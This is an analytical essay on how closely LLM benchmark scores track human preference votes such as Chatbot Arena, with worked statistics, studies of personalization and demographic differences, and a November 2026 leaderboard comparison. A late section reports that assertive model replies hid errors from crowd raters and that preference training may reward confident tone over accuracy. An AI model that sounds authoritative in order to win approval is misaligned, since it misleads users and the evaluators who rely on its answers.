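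That small figure understates how many people would have picked GPT-4o's answers in a blind comparison, because only paying users could select the model, and they had to look for it in a menu. By then OpenAI had also changed the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the complaints and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so the people who left GPT-4o were moving to something different from the GPT-5 they had objected to in August.

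## How closely test scores follow preferences across models

Measuring how often test scores and preferences disagree requires scores and votes for many models, not just a few pairs like GPT-4o and GPT-5. Researchers usually summarize the comparison as a correlation, and their figures range from about zero to 0.96. Much of that variation comes from which models they compared.

### What a correlation can hide

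Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points come to a straight line when models are plotted by test score and arena score. It is 1 if the points all lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling line, and about 0 if there is no straight-line trend. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores, so only their order matters. Kendall's τ, which Zhang and colleagues used for summaries, is higher when the two measures put more pairs of models in the same order.

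These invented figures for eight models show how far the three can differ:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Arena score | 1000 | 1110 | 1200 | 1310 | 1430 | 1420 | 1410 | 1400 |

Pearson's r is 0.996, although the test ranks the best four models in reverse order. The large differences between the weak and strong models mostly determine r, and the 30 arena points separating the top four hardly affect it. Spearman's ρ is 0.76 and Kendall's τ is 0.57, which are still fairly high, even though someone choosing among E, F, G and H would do best to pick the model with the lowest test score.

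A milder version of this affects any test that predicts preferences imperfectly. Statisticians call it range restriction, and it is why the correlation in the latent factor example fell from 0.72 to 0.21 among models of similar ability. Suppose r is 0.9 over all models, and put both scores on scales with a standard deviation of 1. Test scores then account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in arena scores, and everything else accounts for 19%. Now compare only models whose test scores have a quarter of the original spread. The part due to test scores shrinks to 0.81 × 0.25², or about 0.05, while the rest stays at 0.19. Test scores now account for about 21% of the remaining variance, and the square root of that is a correlation of 0.46. In general, if u is the new spread divided by the old one,

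new r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If test scores and preference scores both follow bell curves with correlation r, the chance that people prefer the model with the higher test score in a random pair is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 86% at a correlation of 0.9 and 65% at 0.46. The test's errors are the same size in both cases, but the differences between models are smaller in the second.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere, and the drop in correlation can be steeper in practice. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) asked language models to pick winners in contests between other models, then scored each judge on how consistent its choices were. These scores correlated with the judges' own arena scores at 0.91 overall. The correlation was 0.74 among low performers and 0.76 among middle performers, but only 0.12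 among high performers, so consistency barely predicted arena scores for the models most buyers care about.

### Four sizes of Llama

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct defence of standard tests. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, studied four versions of the company's Llama 2 Chat model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. All four had gone through preference training, so the study avoids the complications of base models.

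The researchers wrote prompts to cover what people commonly ask chat models to do, including requests for a minestrone soup recipe and a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space". For the multi-turn conversations, people chatted with every model on similar topics for 3 to 15 turns. Paid annotators then compared each Llama model's responses with GPT-3.5's on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). At least three people judged each comparison, and 2,104 annotators judged a total of 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples.

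The researchers also collected 160 benchmark scores for each model, counting some parts of larger tests separately, such as single subjects within MMLU. They averaged the human ratings in 55 ways, by broad area, category and subcategory, and correlated each benchmark score with each average. On average, the benchmarks correlated strongly with human preferences in every broad area, whether measured by Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient.

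The exceptions included ratings for safety and for prompts designed to draw out harmful or dishonest replies, which correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Ratings for language assistance (such as rewording a sentence) and open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues found the result for open question answering surprising, since some of the benchmarks test that skill. They suggest that the negative correlations may arise because more capable models cross safety lines more easily, or because safety benchmarks are poor. The first explanation fits better, because poor safety benchmarks would not explain why people's safety ratings fell as scores on unrelated tests rose.

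Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that cheap tests can be surprisingly reliable predictors of preference. Their human data are far better than most, and thousands of annotators make each model's average precise, but the comparison between test scores and preferences still rests on only four models.

With four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. If test scores and ratings were unrelated and normally distributed, every value of r between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so one correlation in ten would exceed 0.8 by chance. Even a perfect Spearman rank correlation fails the usual two-sided test. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly and the same chance of being exact opposites, for a total of about 8%.

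The study's 8,800 correlations don't make up for the small number of models, because they all use the same four. For the same reason, we can conclude little from which benchmarks correlated best with preference. MMLU's questions on nutrition and human aging were among the strongest correlates, while SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was among the weakest. These results don't establish that people care more about a chatbot's knowledge of nutrition than its understanding of other people.

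The researchers also analyzed the table of correlations with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and gives each a number for its strength. Only three of the numbers were not zero, and three is the most that four models allow. A correlation depends only on how far each model's score is from the average of the four, and those four differences must add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth. The researchers took the three patterns to mean that three underlying dimensions explain most of the results, but random numbers for four models would also have produced three patterns.

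Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a linear model to three of the Llamas, using roughly 150 benchmark scores to predict human ratings, and then used it to predict the ratings of the fourth. Most predictions were close. But with far more benchmarks than models, many sets of weights fit the three training models perfectly. The usual choice, the set with the smallest weights, predicts the fourth model's rating as a weighted combination of the other three ratings, which should work well when ratings change smoothly with model size. The researchers themselves warn against reading too much into these predictions.

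The four models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, which would be a problem even in a larger sample of the same kind. Bigger models tend to score higher on tests and to be better liked, so anything else that increases with size will also correlate with preference. A model's file size would probably have predicted the ratings about as well as MMLU did. The study is decent evidence that making a model bigger usually improves both its test scores and its popularity. It cannot show that a test would pick the more popular of two models from different companies, because its comparisons between companies all involve GPT-3.5, which serves only as a common baseline.

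### Comparisons across many models

Studies that mix models from many developers come closer to answering that question. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) designed *MixEval* to see how well a test with known answers could do if its questions resembled real ones. They collected questions people had asked on the web and matched each to the most similar question in existing benchmarks, so the test had real users' mix of topics and the benchmarks' answer keys. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's, and running it cost about 6% as much as running MMLU.

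The high correlation is strong evidence that test scores carry some information about preferences. It also weakens the inference from premise 3, because the questions still had fixed answers and nobody had to judge a letter or a poem. But the models ranged from small open ones to the best commercial ones of early 2024, and across such a wide range the correlation can be high even if test scores often misorder models that rank close together.

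Developers of a new benchmark commonly justify it by its correlation with an established one, often Chatbot Arena. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, which covers more than 40 benchmarks and introduces a software package called BenchBench, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found that this correlation depends heavily on choices that papers seldom explain, including which models to compare and which established benchmark to use. Agreement was much lower among a few models with adjacent rankings than among models drawn from the whole list. They recommend using at least ten models and reporting agreement separately for models ranked close together and models ranked far apart.

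The language of a test also affects how closely its scores follow preferences. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) set up an arena for models that answer in Basque and compared the votes with test scores in three languages. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a Spearman correlation above 0.80 with the votes. English benchmarks had a positive but not significant correlation on average, and Spanish ones had none. Some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, because training that improved a model's Basque had made its other languages worse.

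One English test, the Basque culture section of the trivia benchmark BertaQA, did follow the Basque votes about as well as its Basque version. The researchers suspect that voters had asked similar questions. A test can therefore predict preferences well even if it isn't in the voters' language, as long as it covers the right topics. The Basque study also shows that differences in training recipes can make scores diverge from votes. If the models had shared a recipe and differed only in size, their English and Basque would probably have improved together, and an English test would have appeared to predict the votes well.

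Small samples make some published figures hard to interpret. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks models on multi-turn conversations in European languages and compares its ranking with others. Kendall's τ was 0.60 against Arena's ranking, 0.40 against GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.20 against HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions) and 0.00 against BrowseComp, which tests web research. Agreement may decline steadily from conversation towards specialist work, but the comparison covers only five models, which form ten pairs. Arena's ranking agreed with the paper's on eight pairs, and BrowseComp's on five. Two unrelated rankings would agree on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time. The researchers call the values descriptive and not significant.

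### Errors in the votes

Correlations can also be low because the human preference scores are noisy. If half of the variation in a set of arena scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.64.

*SlopBench* (2026) used a program to measure "slop", the repetitive phrasing common in AI writing, and compared the results with crowd ratings of the same 18 models. People should have preferred the models with less slop, but the correlation was only −0.115, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.37. Even a perfect measure of slop might have shown no correlation, because the crowd had supplied only about 160 results per model. In a simulation where the crowd found all 18 models equally sloppy, chance alone spread the ratings almost as widely as in the real data.

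More votes reduce random noise in Arena's rankings but don't correct systematic errors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had tested unreleased models privately on Arena and published only selected scores. It also found that owners of commercial models received more of Arena's data than developers of open ones, which made it possible to tune their models to Arena.

Selective publication raises scores even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a margin of error of 10 points either way, and publishes the best result. On average, the published score will be about 8 points too high until further votes correct it. That can move a model up several places among the leading models. A test that ranked such a model lower would seem to match people's preferences poorly, even though it matched them better than the arena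 score did.

### Programmers at work

Coding should suit fixed-answer tests, because programmers want code that works and a program can check whether it does. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with programmers' choices in *Copilot Arena*. Their add-on for a popular code editor shows a programmer two code completions from different models and records which one the programmer accepts. They collected more than 11,000 choices among ten models.

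The ranking from these choices had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the fixed coding tests Chi and colleagues checked, and 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena. Some smaller models did better on the tests than in the editor. Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the tasks, since people in an editor are often filling a gap in the middle of a long file, whereas a typical test asks for a short, self-contained function.

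Ten models are again too few for a precise estimate. A measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, and one of 0.62 with values from about 0 to 0.9. The study is therefore weak evidence that coding tests are unrelated to programmers' preferences, but better evidence against the assumption that the two must be closely related because code can be checked. When two completions both work, the programmer will choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the code fits the style of the file or does slightly more than they wanted.

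### Leading models in November 2026

Many of the current leading models have both votes and test results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. The version it launched on 27 October weights office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning at a quarter each. Many of the tasks are long ones for agents, and most are harder and more specialized than what people type into a chat window.

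The table compares the index with Arena scores for 16–22 November, as given in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site. One Arena column covers ordinary text requests, and the other covers web pages that the models build. The index figures are from 17 and 18 November, except those for Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are from 27 October.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Arena, text | Arena, web pages |
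|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | highest of all | 1503 | 1824 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1527 | 1769 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60 | 1513 | 1765 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 1506 | 1819 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 1520 | outside the top ten |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1482 | 1683 |

(Effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers, don't match in every case. For example, the index has Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and the text board has it one or more settings lower.)

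The index and the text votes put 8 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and 6 in opposite orders. The remaining pair is tied on the index. Kimi is last on both measures, which accounts for five of the eight agreements. Among the other five models, the measures agree on three pairs and disagree on six. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, but we would expect this pattern from range restriction.

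Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest case of test scores and preferences disagreeing. It took first place on Arena's text board at the start of October with 1525 points (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*) and stayed there until Carbon overtook it. On 27 October it ranked sixth on the index, 8 points behind Opus 5.5. Noise in the votes doesn't explain the difference, because in November Argon was still 14 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the text board, and their margins of error are only 5 and 6 points.

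Claude Fable 5.2 shows the reverse pattern. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it first on 17 November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, Carbon and Opus 5.5. It ranked seventh on the text board, 24 points behind Carbon and tied with Fable 5.1, its predecessor from September, and Opus 4.6, a much older model.

OpenAI's models also did better on tests than on Arena's text board. GPT-6 Astra was second on the index on 27 October, with 57 points. It had been on the text board since 11 September, according to Arena's changelog, but no OpenAI model was in the top ten there in the week of 16–22 November. GPT-6.2 Astra had just come out and may not have had enough votes to be listed.

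Test scores and preferences sometimes agree on the leading model. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the index when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared on 28 October, and it also led the text board in November.

These disagreements also look smaller when the ratings are converted into votes. Under the rating formula, Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 means it should win 53% of their comparisons. Someone who chose Fable for its test results would have picked the less popular model, but only by a small margin. The top ten models on the text board are all within 26 points of each other.

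The web page votes are much closer to the index. Fable 5.2 leads, Argon is outside the top ten, and at least 11 of the 15 pairs are in the same order as on the index. Both columns record human choices, so how closely test scores follow preferences depends partly on what people are choosing between. Visitors can see some web page failures at once, such as a button that does nothing, and preventing them takes skills similar to those in the index's coding tests. The web page scores are also more spread out, with the top ten covering 81 points, so any test has larger differences to detect.

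The newest models may have improved in ways that few people's ordinary text requests reveal. Anthropic's three versions of Fable joined the text board in June, September and November, and they score 1504, 1503 and 1503. On the index, however, Fable 5.2 is several points above every model listed in late October. Newer versions can also score lower than older ones. For the week of 9–15 November, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.8 in 27th place with 1482 points, about 20 fewer than Opus 4.6.

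The choice of tests can matter almost as much as the choice between tests and votes. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the previous version of the firm's index. Four weeks later, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57 on the new version, for which the firm had dropped three benchmarks, including one based on GDPval, added two and revised three others. Comparing Arena with the old index would have shown much less disagreement about Argon than comparing it with the new one. It helps to check whether different tests give similar results before concluding that test scores differ from people's preferences.

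### Why market share is not a vote

Some comparisons use market share instead of votes, assuming that people use the models they prefer. They do to some extent, but price can easily outweigh a small difference in quality. In September 2026, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 points and $40 per million tokens, and GLM-5.3-Flash at 1475 points and $0.21. Under the rating formula, people would choose Fable's answer about 54% of the time. A business that sorts millions of customer emails has an obvious reason to choose GLM, which costs about 190 times less, even if its staff preferred Fable's answer in every side-by-side comparison.

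Availability also distorts usage figures. When Argon took the lead on the text board, Google was offering it only to selected users, so a ranking by usage would have put the most preferred model near the bottom. Defaults distort usage figures too, as with GPT-4o's tiny share of use before OpenAI removed it.

A correlation between test scores and usage is also hard to interpret because companies advertise test scores and buyers read them. A high score can bring in customers who would not have preferred the model's answers in a blind comparison. Arena's votes are blind, so advertised scores don't influence them.

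### Size, training recipe and close rivals

The studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because they compare different sets of models. When a developer makes a model larger, or trains a new generation on more and better data, most abilities improve together. The general ability F in the earlier equations for test score and popularity then varies a great deal, so scores on almost any sensible test will follow preferences. The models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study differ in size in this way, and those in *MixEval* differ in both size and generation. The high correlations in these studies are real, and a person choosing between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one from the same family can rely on them.

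Training recipes can make test scores and preferences diverge, since a company decides how much effort to put into conversation, a particular language or long agent tasks. In an early example, the small Vicuna outscored Alpaca on open-ended requests but trailed it on MMLU. The Basque models are a clearer example. Argon and Fable 5.2 may be another, although nobody outside Google and Anthropic knows how their training differed.

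Among models with similar test scores, these differences in recipe explain more of the variation in votes because of range restriction, and the gaps in votes are small enough for noise to matter. A correlation of 0.9 across a hundred models is therefore little evidence of whether the top model on a test will beat the fifth in a vote. Finding out would require many pairs of models from different companies with nearly equal test scores, and enough votes on each pair to distinguish a 53% preference from an even split. At the usual 5% significance level, that takes at least a thousand decisive votes per pair, and about twice as many for a good chance of detecting the difference.

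## Whose preferences an average represents

A model that wins 53% of its votes could be slightly better in nearly everyone's opinion. It could also be much better in the opinion of some people and much worse in the opinion of others. The win rate is the same either way, because it is an average over whoever voted:

W = Σ w_g × p_g

Here w_g is the share of the votes that come from group g, and p_g is the model's win rate within that group.

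Suppose 60% of users choose model A over model B in 80% of their votes, and the other 40% choose A in only 10%. If everyone votes equally often, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52% of the votes, and ranks first. If the two groups were the same size, A would win 45% and rank second, even though the preferences within each group were the same. In the first case, the rating formula gives A an overall lead of 14 points, which matches neither group's preferences, since A leads by 241 points in the first group and trails by 382 in the second.

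A model can win on average even when most users prefer its rival. If 40% of users choose model A over model B in 90% of their votes, and the other 60% choose A in 30% of theirs, A wins 54% of the votes even though 60% of users prefer B.

Arena's public data make it hard to tell how common such splits are. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), Arena had gathered an average of fewer than three votes per user by January 2024, and a single Bradley-Terry fit treats differences in taste as noise around one shared ranking.

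### A separate ranking for each user

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, avoided this problem by studying only the 115 users, out of 13,383 in a public Arena dataset, who had voted at least 25 times. They rated up to 20 models for each user from that user's votes alone, then calculated Spearman's ρ between the personal ranking and the overall one. They did this with both Bradley-Terry and Elo.

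| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Lowest | −0.55 | −0.32 |
| Highest | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Users with a significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1, which the researchers call near zero or negative. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

Elo and Bradley-Terry used the same votes, so the difference between their columns is a reason for caution. The two methods treat models with few votes differently. Elo starts every model at 1000 and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a model with one win and no losses stays near the middle. Bradley-Terry has no such limit. If a model has won its only vote, a higher rating always fits that vote better, so the rating climbs until the software stops it. The model can then rank above one that has won nine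 votes out of ten.

Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences better, while Elo smooths them towards the overall ranking. But a personal Elo ranking starts with all models level and uses only that user's votes, so the overall ranking cannot affect it. The Elo figure of 0.43 must come from the users' own choices. The much lower Bradley-Terry figure probably reflects the method more than anyone's tastes.

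Even 0.43 doesn't show that tastes differ much, because a small number of votes would lower the correlation if everyone's tastes were identical. These users sent 59 different prompts on average, which puts each of 20 models in about six votes. If a third of those are ties or "both are bad", four decisive votes remain, and a rating based on four votes has a standard error of about 174 points. Suppose the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 120 points. The expected correlation between a personal ranking and the true one is then about

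120 / √(120² + 174²) = 0.57

For someone with 25 votes it is about 0.41. By this rough calculation, shared tastes and short records could together produce something close to the Elo result.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates how many votes are needed for a 90% chance of detecting which of two models people prefer. The median pair among those with many Arena votes, where one model wins about 82% of decisive votes, needs 26. A pair split 58 to 42 needs 395. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so someone with 59 votes cannot come close to settling them all.

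As precautions, Gârbacea and colleagues left out models that a user had never voted on and tested whether the average correlations differed from zero. They did not report a comparison with the correlations that identical tastes would produce, which would be more useful. They also did not report splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If those two rankings agreed no better with each other than with the overall ranking, there would be little sign of personal taste.

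The researchers trained neural networks to predict a user's model ratings from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. With Elo ratings, the networks' errors were 35% smaller than the errors from using the average ratings for everyone. With Bradley-Terry ratings, they were 12% smaller. This is weak evidence of real differences between users, because the test covered only 18 users and the researchers had chosen the networks' designs based on their results for the same 18.

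### Estimating how widely tastes vary

With so few votes per person, it is easier to estimate how tastes vary across a population than to work out what each person likes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates this variation from 115,396 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. In its statistical model, the appeal of a response depends on its accuracy (as graded by a language model), features such as length and tables, and which language model wrote it. Each user can weight these differently, and the paper uses the votes only to estimate how widely the weights vary.

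The average user slightly likes tables, so a response with a table should beat an otherwise identical response without one 54% of the time. But 42% of users would prefer the response without the table. Users are split almost evenly on emoji, which 46% dislike. They agree more about length, since only 9% prefer shorter responses.

Out of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but some other model was best for 53% of users. Most of them would gain only a little by switching. If every user got their own best model, they would prefer its responses to Gemini's in 55% of comparisons, or roughly 59% among the users whose model changed. A leaderboard can therefore put the wrong model first for most users without making them much worse off.

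The gains are larger when the choice also depends on the request. When the best response for each user and prompt was picked from ten models' finished responses, it beat Gemini's 65% of the time. The models picked this way averaged 63 on an older version of Artificial Analysis's index, against 70 for Gemini, so giving people what they liked meant using models with lower test scores. But much of the gain comes from having ten responses to choose from, since picking from ten of Gemini's own responses won 61% of the time.

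All these win rates are predictions, because Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes. They also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes. In this data, someone who wants a long answer on Monday and a short one on Tuesday looks like two people who disagree. If much of the variation comes from such changes, fewer than 53% of users have a different best model.

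### What the voters ask about

The groups in the formula at the start can be topics instead of people. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025, and sorted the prompts into a hierarchy of topics. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI. Programming makes up a far smaller share of the public's messages to ChatGPT.

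They then ranked the models separately within each of 53 mid-level topics and compared the results with the overall ranking.

| Topic | Spearman's ρ with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Some of the lower figures partly reflect noise, since a single topic has far fewer votes than the whole dataset. But a few models' ranks changed too much for noise to be a good explanation. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. If the share of mathematics prompts increased, MiniMax-M1 would climb the overall ranking, even though neither the model nor people's opinions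 of its answers had changed.

The overall ranking doesn't suit all programmers, even though they supplied so many of the prompts. The ranking for web front ends, a programming topic, was among the least similar to the overall one.

Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of them, presumably often for no good reason. These prompts account for less than 1% of the votes, so they can't have changed the overall ranking much.

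### Age, country and values

Researchers can't break down Arena's ranking by voters' age or nationality because the public votes don't include that information. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group voters only by the language of their prompts. Other researchers have recruited their own participants.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including census-matched samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and many of the conversations were deliberately about values or controversial subjects. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Chance may explain much of these differences, because the leading models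 often changed places when the researchers drew different random samples of 100 people, and only about 900 participants came from countries other than Britain and the United States.

In a more informative test, they let small groups drawn from the American sample choose the model that the group rated highest, then checked how well it suited everyone else. All-male groups tended to choose models that the full sample liked less than those chosen by mixed groups. Groups of 100 white participants chose well for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% expected by chance.

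*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest study to weight its voters. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. They collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Each person chose a topic, chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns and picked an overall winner. They then estimated how each age, ethnic and political group differed from the average, and combined the groups in proportion to their census shares.

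| Voters grouped by | Average difference between a model's group rank and overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some would change rank by chance. But the recruited groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved ranks about equally in all three rows. The larger figure for age therefore probably reflects a real difference. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

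Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly won on the census-weighted average, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. It also came first among older people in both countries. Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes also found that it was the average user's best model, so a self-selected crowd and a weighted sample agreed on first place. But Petrova and colleagues note that it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of conventional benchmarks from Stanford, so correcting the sample of voters doesn't by itself bring preferences into line with test scores.

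Preferences may also vary with occupation. Scale AI, a data-labelling company with its own leaderboard, reports that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models for coding.

Votes can also understate disagreement, because people can choose only between the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who each tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss." One might want comfort that draws on their faith, and the other secular advice. If both answers offer secular advice, the users' votes won't show this difference.

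To find out what people would choose from a wider range, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English replies consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of participants' preferences. The options in the survey were meant to bring out differences in values, so people might disagree less over answers to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

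### One model for many users

Disagreement limits how well any single score can predict what a particular person will choose. In the first example, even a test that always identified the average winner would predict A every time and get only about 52% of votes right. Someone who knew each voter's group could get about 84% right. Similarly, a benchmark that perfectly reproduced Arena's overall ranking would correlate at only 0.60 with the ranking for data processing. A data analyst might conclude that the benchmark had failed to measure preferences, when it had measured the average exactly and the analyst needed the preferences for data processing instead.

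Differences in taste don't explain every mismatch in the earlier sections, because a metric can also get the average preference wrong. Readers often disagreed over single articles but preferred GPT-3's news summaries on average, and ROUGE still ranked GPT-3 last.

A developer can reply that the average is exactly what they need. A company that must release one model to millions of people can't give each of them a favourite, so it makes sense to choose the one that wins most often. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, provide some support for this. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants compared four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. One was a small Llama model with no further training. Another had only a description of the user in its instructions, and it ran on the small model for some participants and on a larger one for others. For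 the other two, the researchers had trained the small model further, once on everyone's earlier ratings and once to adapt to each person's own ratings as well. These are the shares of first choices, based on one response from each:

| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the user | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No further training | 22.0% |
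| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. After longer conversations, people were not significantly more likely to rank the adapted version first than the pooled one. This may understate what personal training can do, since the researchers had only about 45 earlier ratings per person. People are also hard to predict from their own past choices. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time.

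The developer's reply works only if the average is over the right people. A company whose customers are mostly over 55 would be wrong to pick Magistral because it ranked first among young people, and a maker of accounting software has little use for votes on web pages and greetings. An average over their own customers' requests would be a better target for these companies than Arena's average.

A company can also release one model and let it behave differently for different users. Fradkin and colleagues predict that Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat its usual responses 68% of the time if its instructions listed the user's tastes. But this prediction assumes the company knows those tastes, and 42% of the gain comes from adding links, which raise a response's predicted appeal whether or not they work. In the experiment with real people, adding a description of the user made the model less popular,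 largely because its responses became shorter.

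## Preferred answers and good answers

Even an average over the right users is a poor target if those users pick bad answers. If the four premises are true, test scores often differ from people's choices, but the premises don't establish which of the two is wrong. Counting the difference against the tests also assumes that the answer people prefer is the better one.

Whether people prefer the better answer depends on when they choose. Suppose a tenant asks whether they can leave a flat six months early. One reply confidently says yes, with two weeks' notice. The other says it depends on whether the lease has a break clause. The tenant may well choose the first reply at a glance, but would choose the second after reading the lease and finding no such clause.

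People who check whether answers are accurate don't always choose the one that serves them. Someone who asks about a business plan may prefer a flattering reply, even after confirming that every sentence in it is true, and go on to lose their savings. Arena's visitors can check answers before they vote, but they don't have to.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what people's ratings leave out. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four models and by people. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Of these, refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores most, while factual errors and misstatements of material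 in the request lowered them much less.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers again marked errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked about 300 of the 1,500 replies themselves. The table shows the percentage of replies in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

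| Tone | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misstatements: crowd | Misstatements: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. The crowd found factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious replies, about a fifth of their rate in replies with no instruction, and less than a tenth in assertive replies.

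The researchers' own error rates, 12.5% and 24.6%, are rough because they checked only about 60 replies in each tone. The rates probably represent about 6 and 14 errors, so it is unclear whether assertive replies really contained more errors. It is much clearer that the crowd missed most of the errors in assertive replies.

Raters also gave higher scores to replies that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run in either direction, since a good reply may sound more assured. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose replies got similar scores. But the models differed in many other ways, so this is only a hint that preference training makes replies sound confident faster than it improves them.

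The workers who marked errors in the first experiment also gave overall scores, which provides a small test of whether checking for errors changes preferences. Their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who only rated quality. The people who only rated quality put Falcon 40B ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76, while those who had looked for errors put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66. The gaps are small, and a list of errors may make people care more about those errors than they otherwise would. The experiment mostly concerns readers, who have probably changed less than the models, which are long obsolete.

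### How Arena adjusts for style

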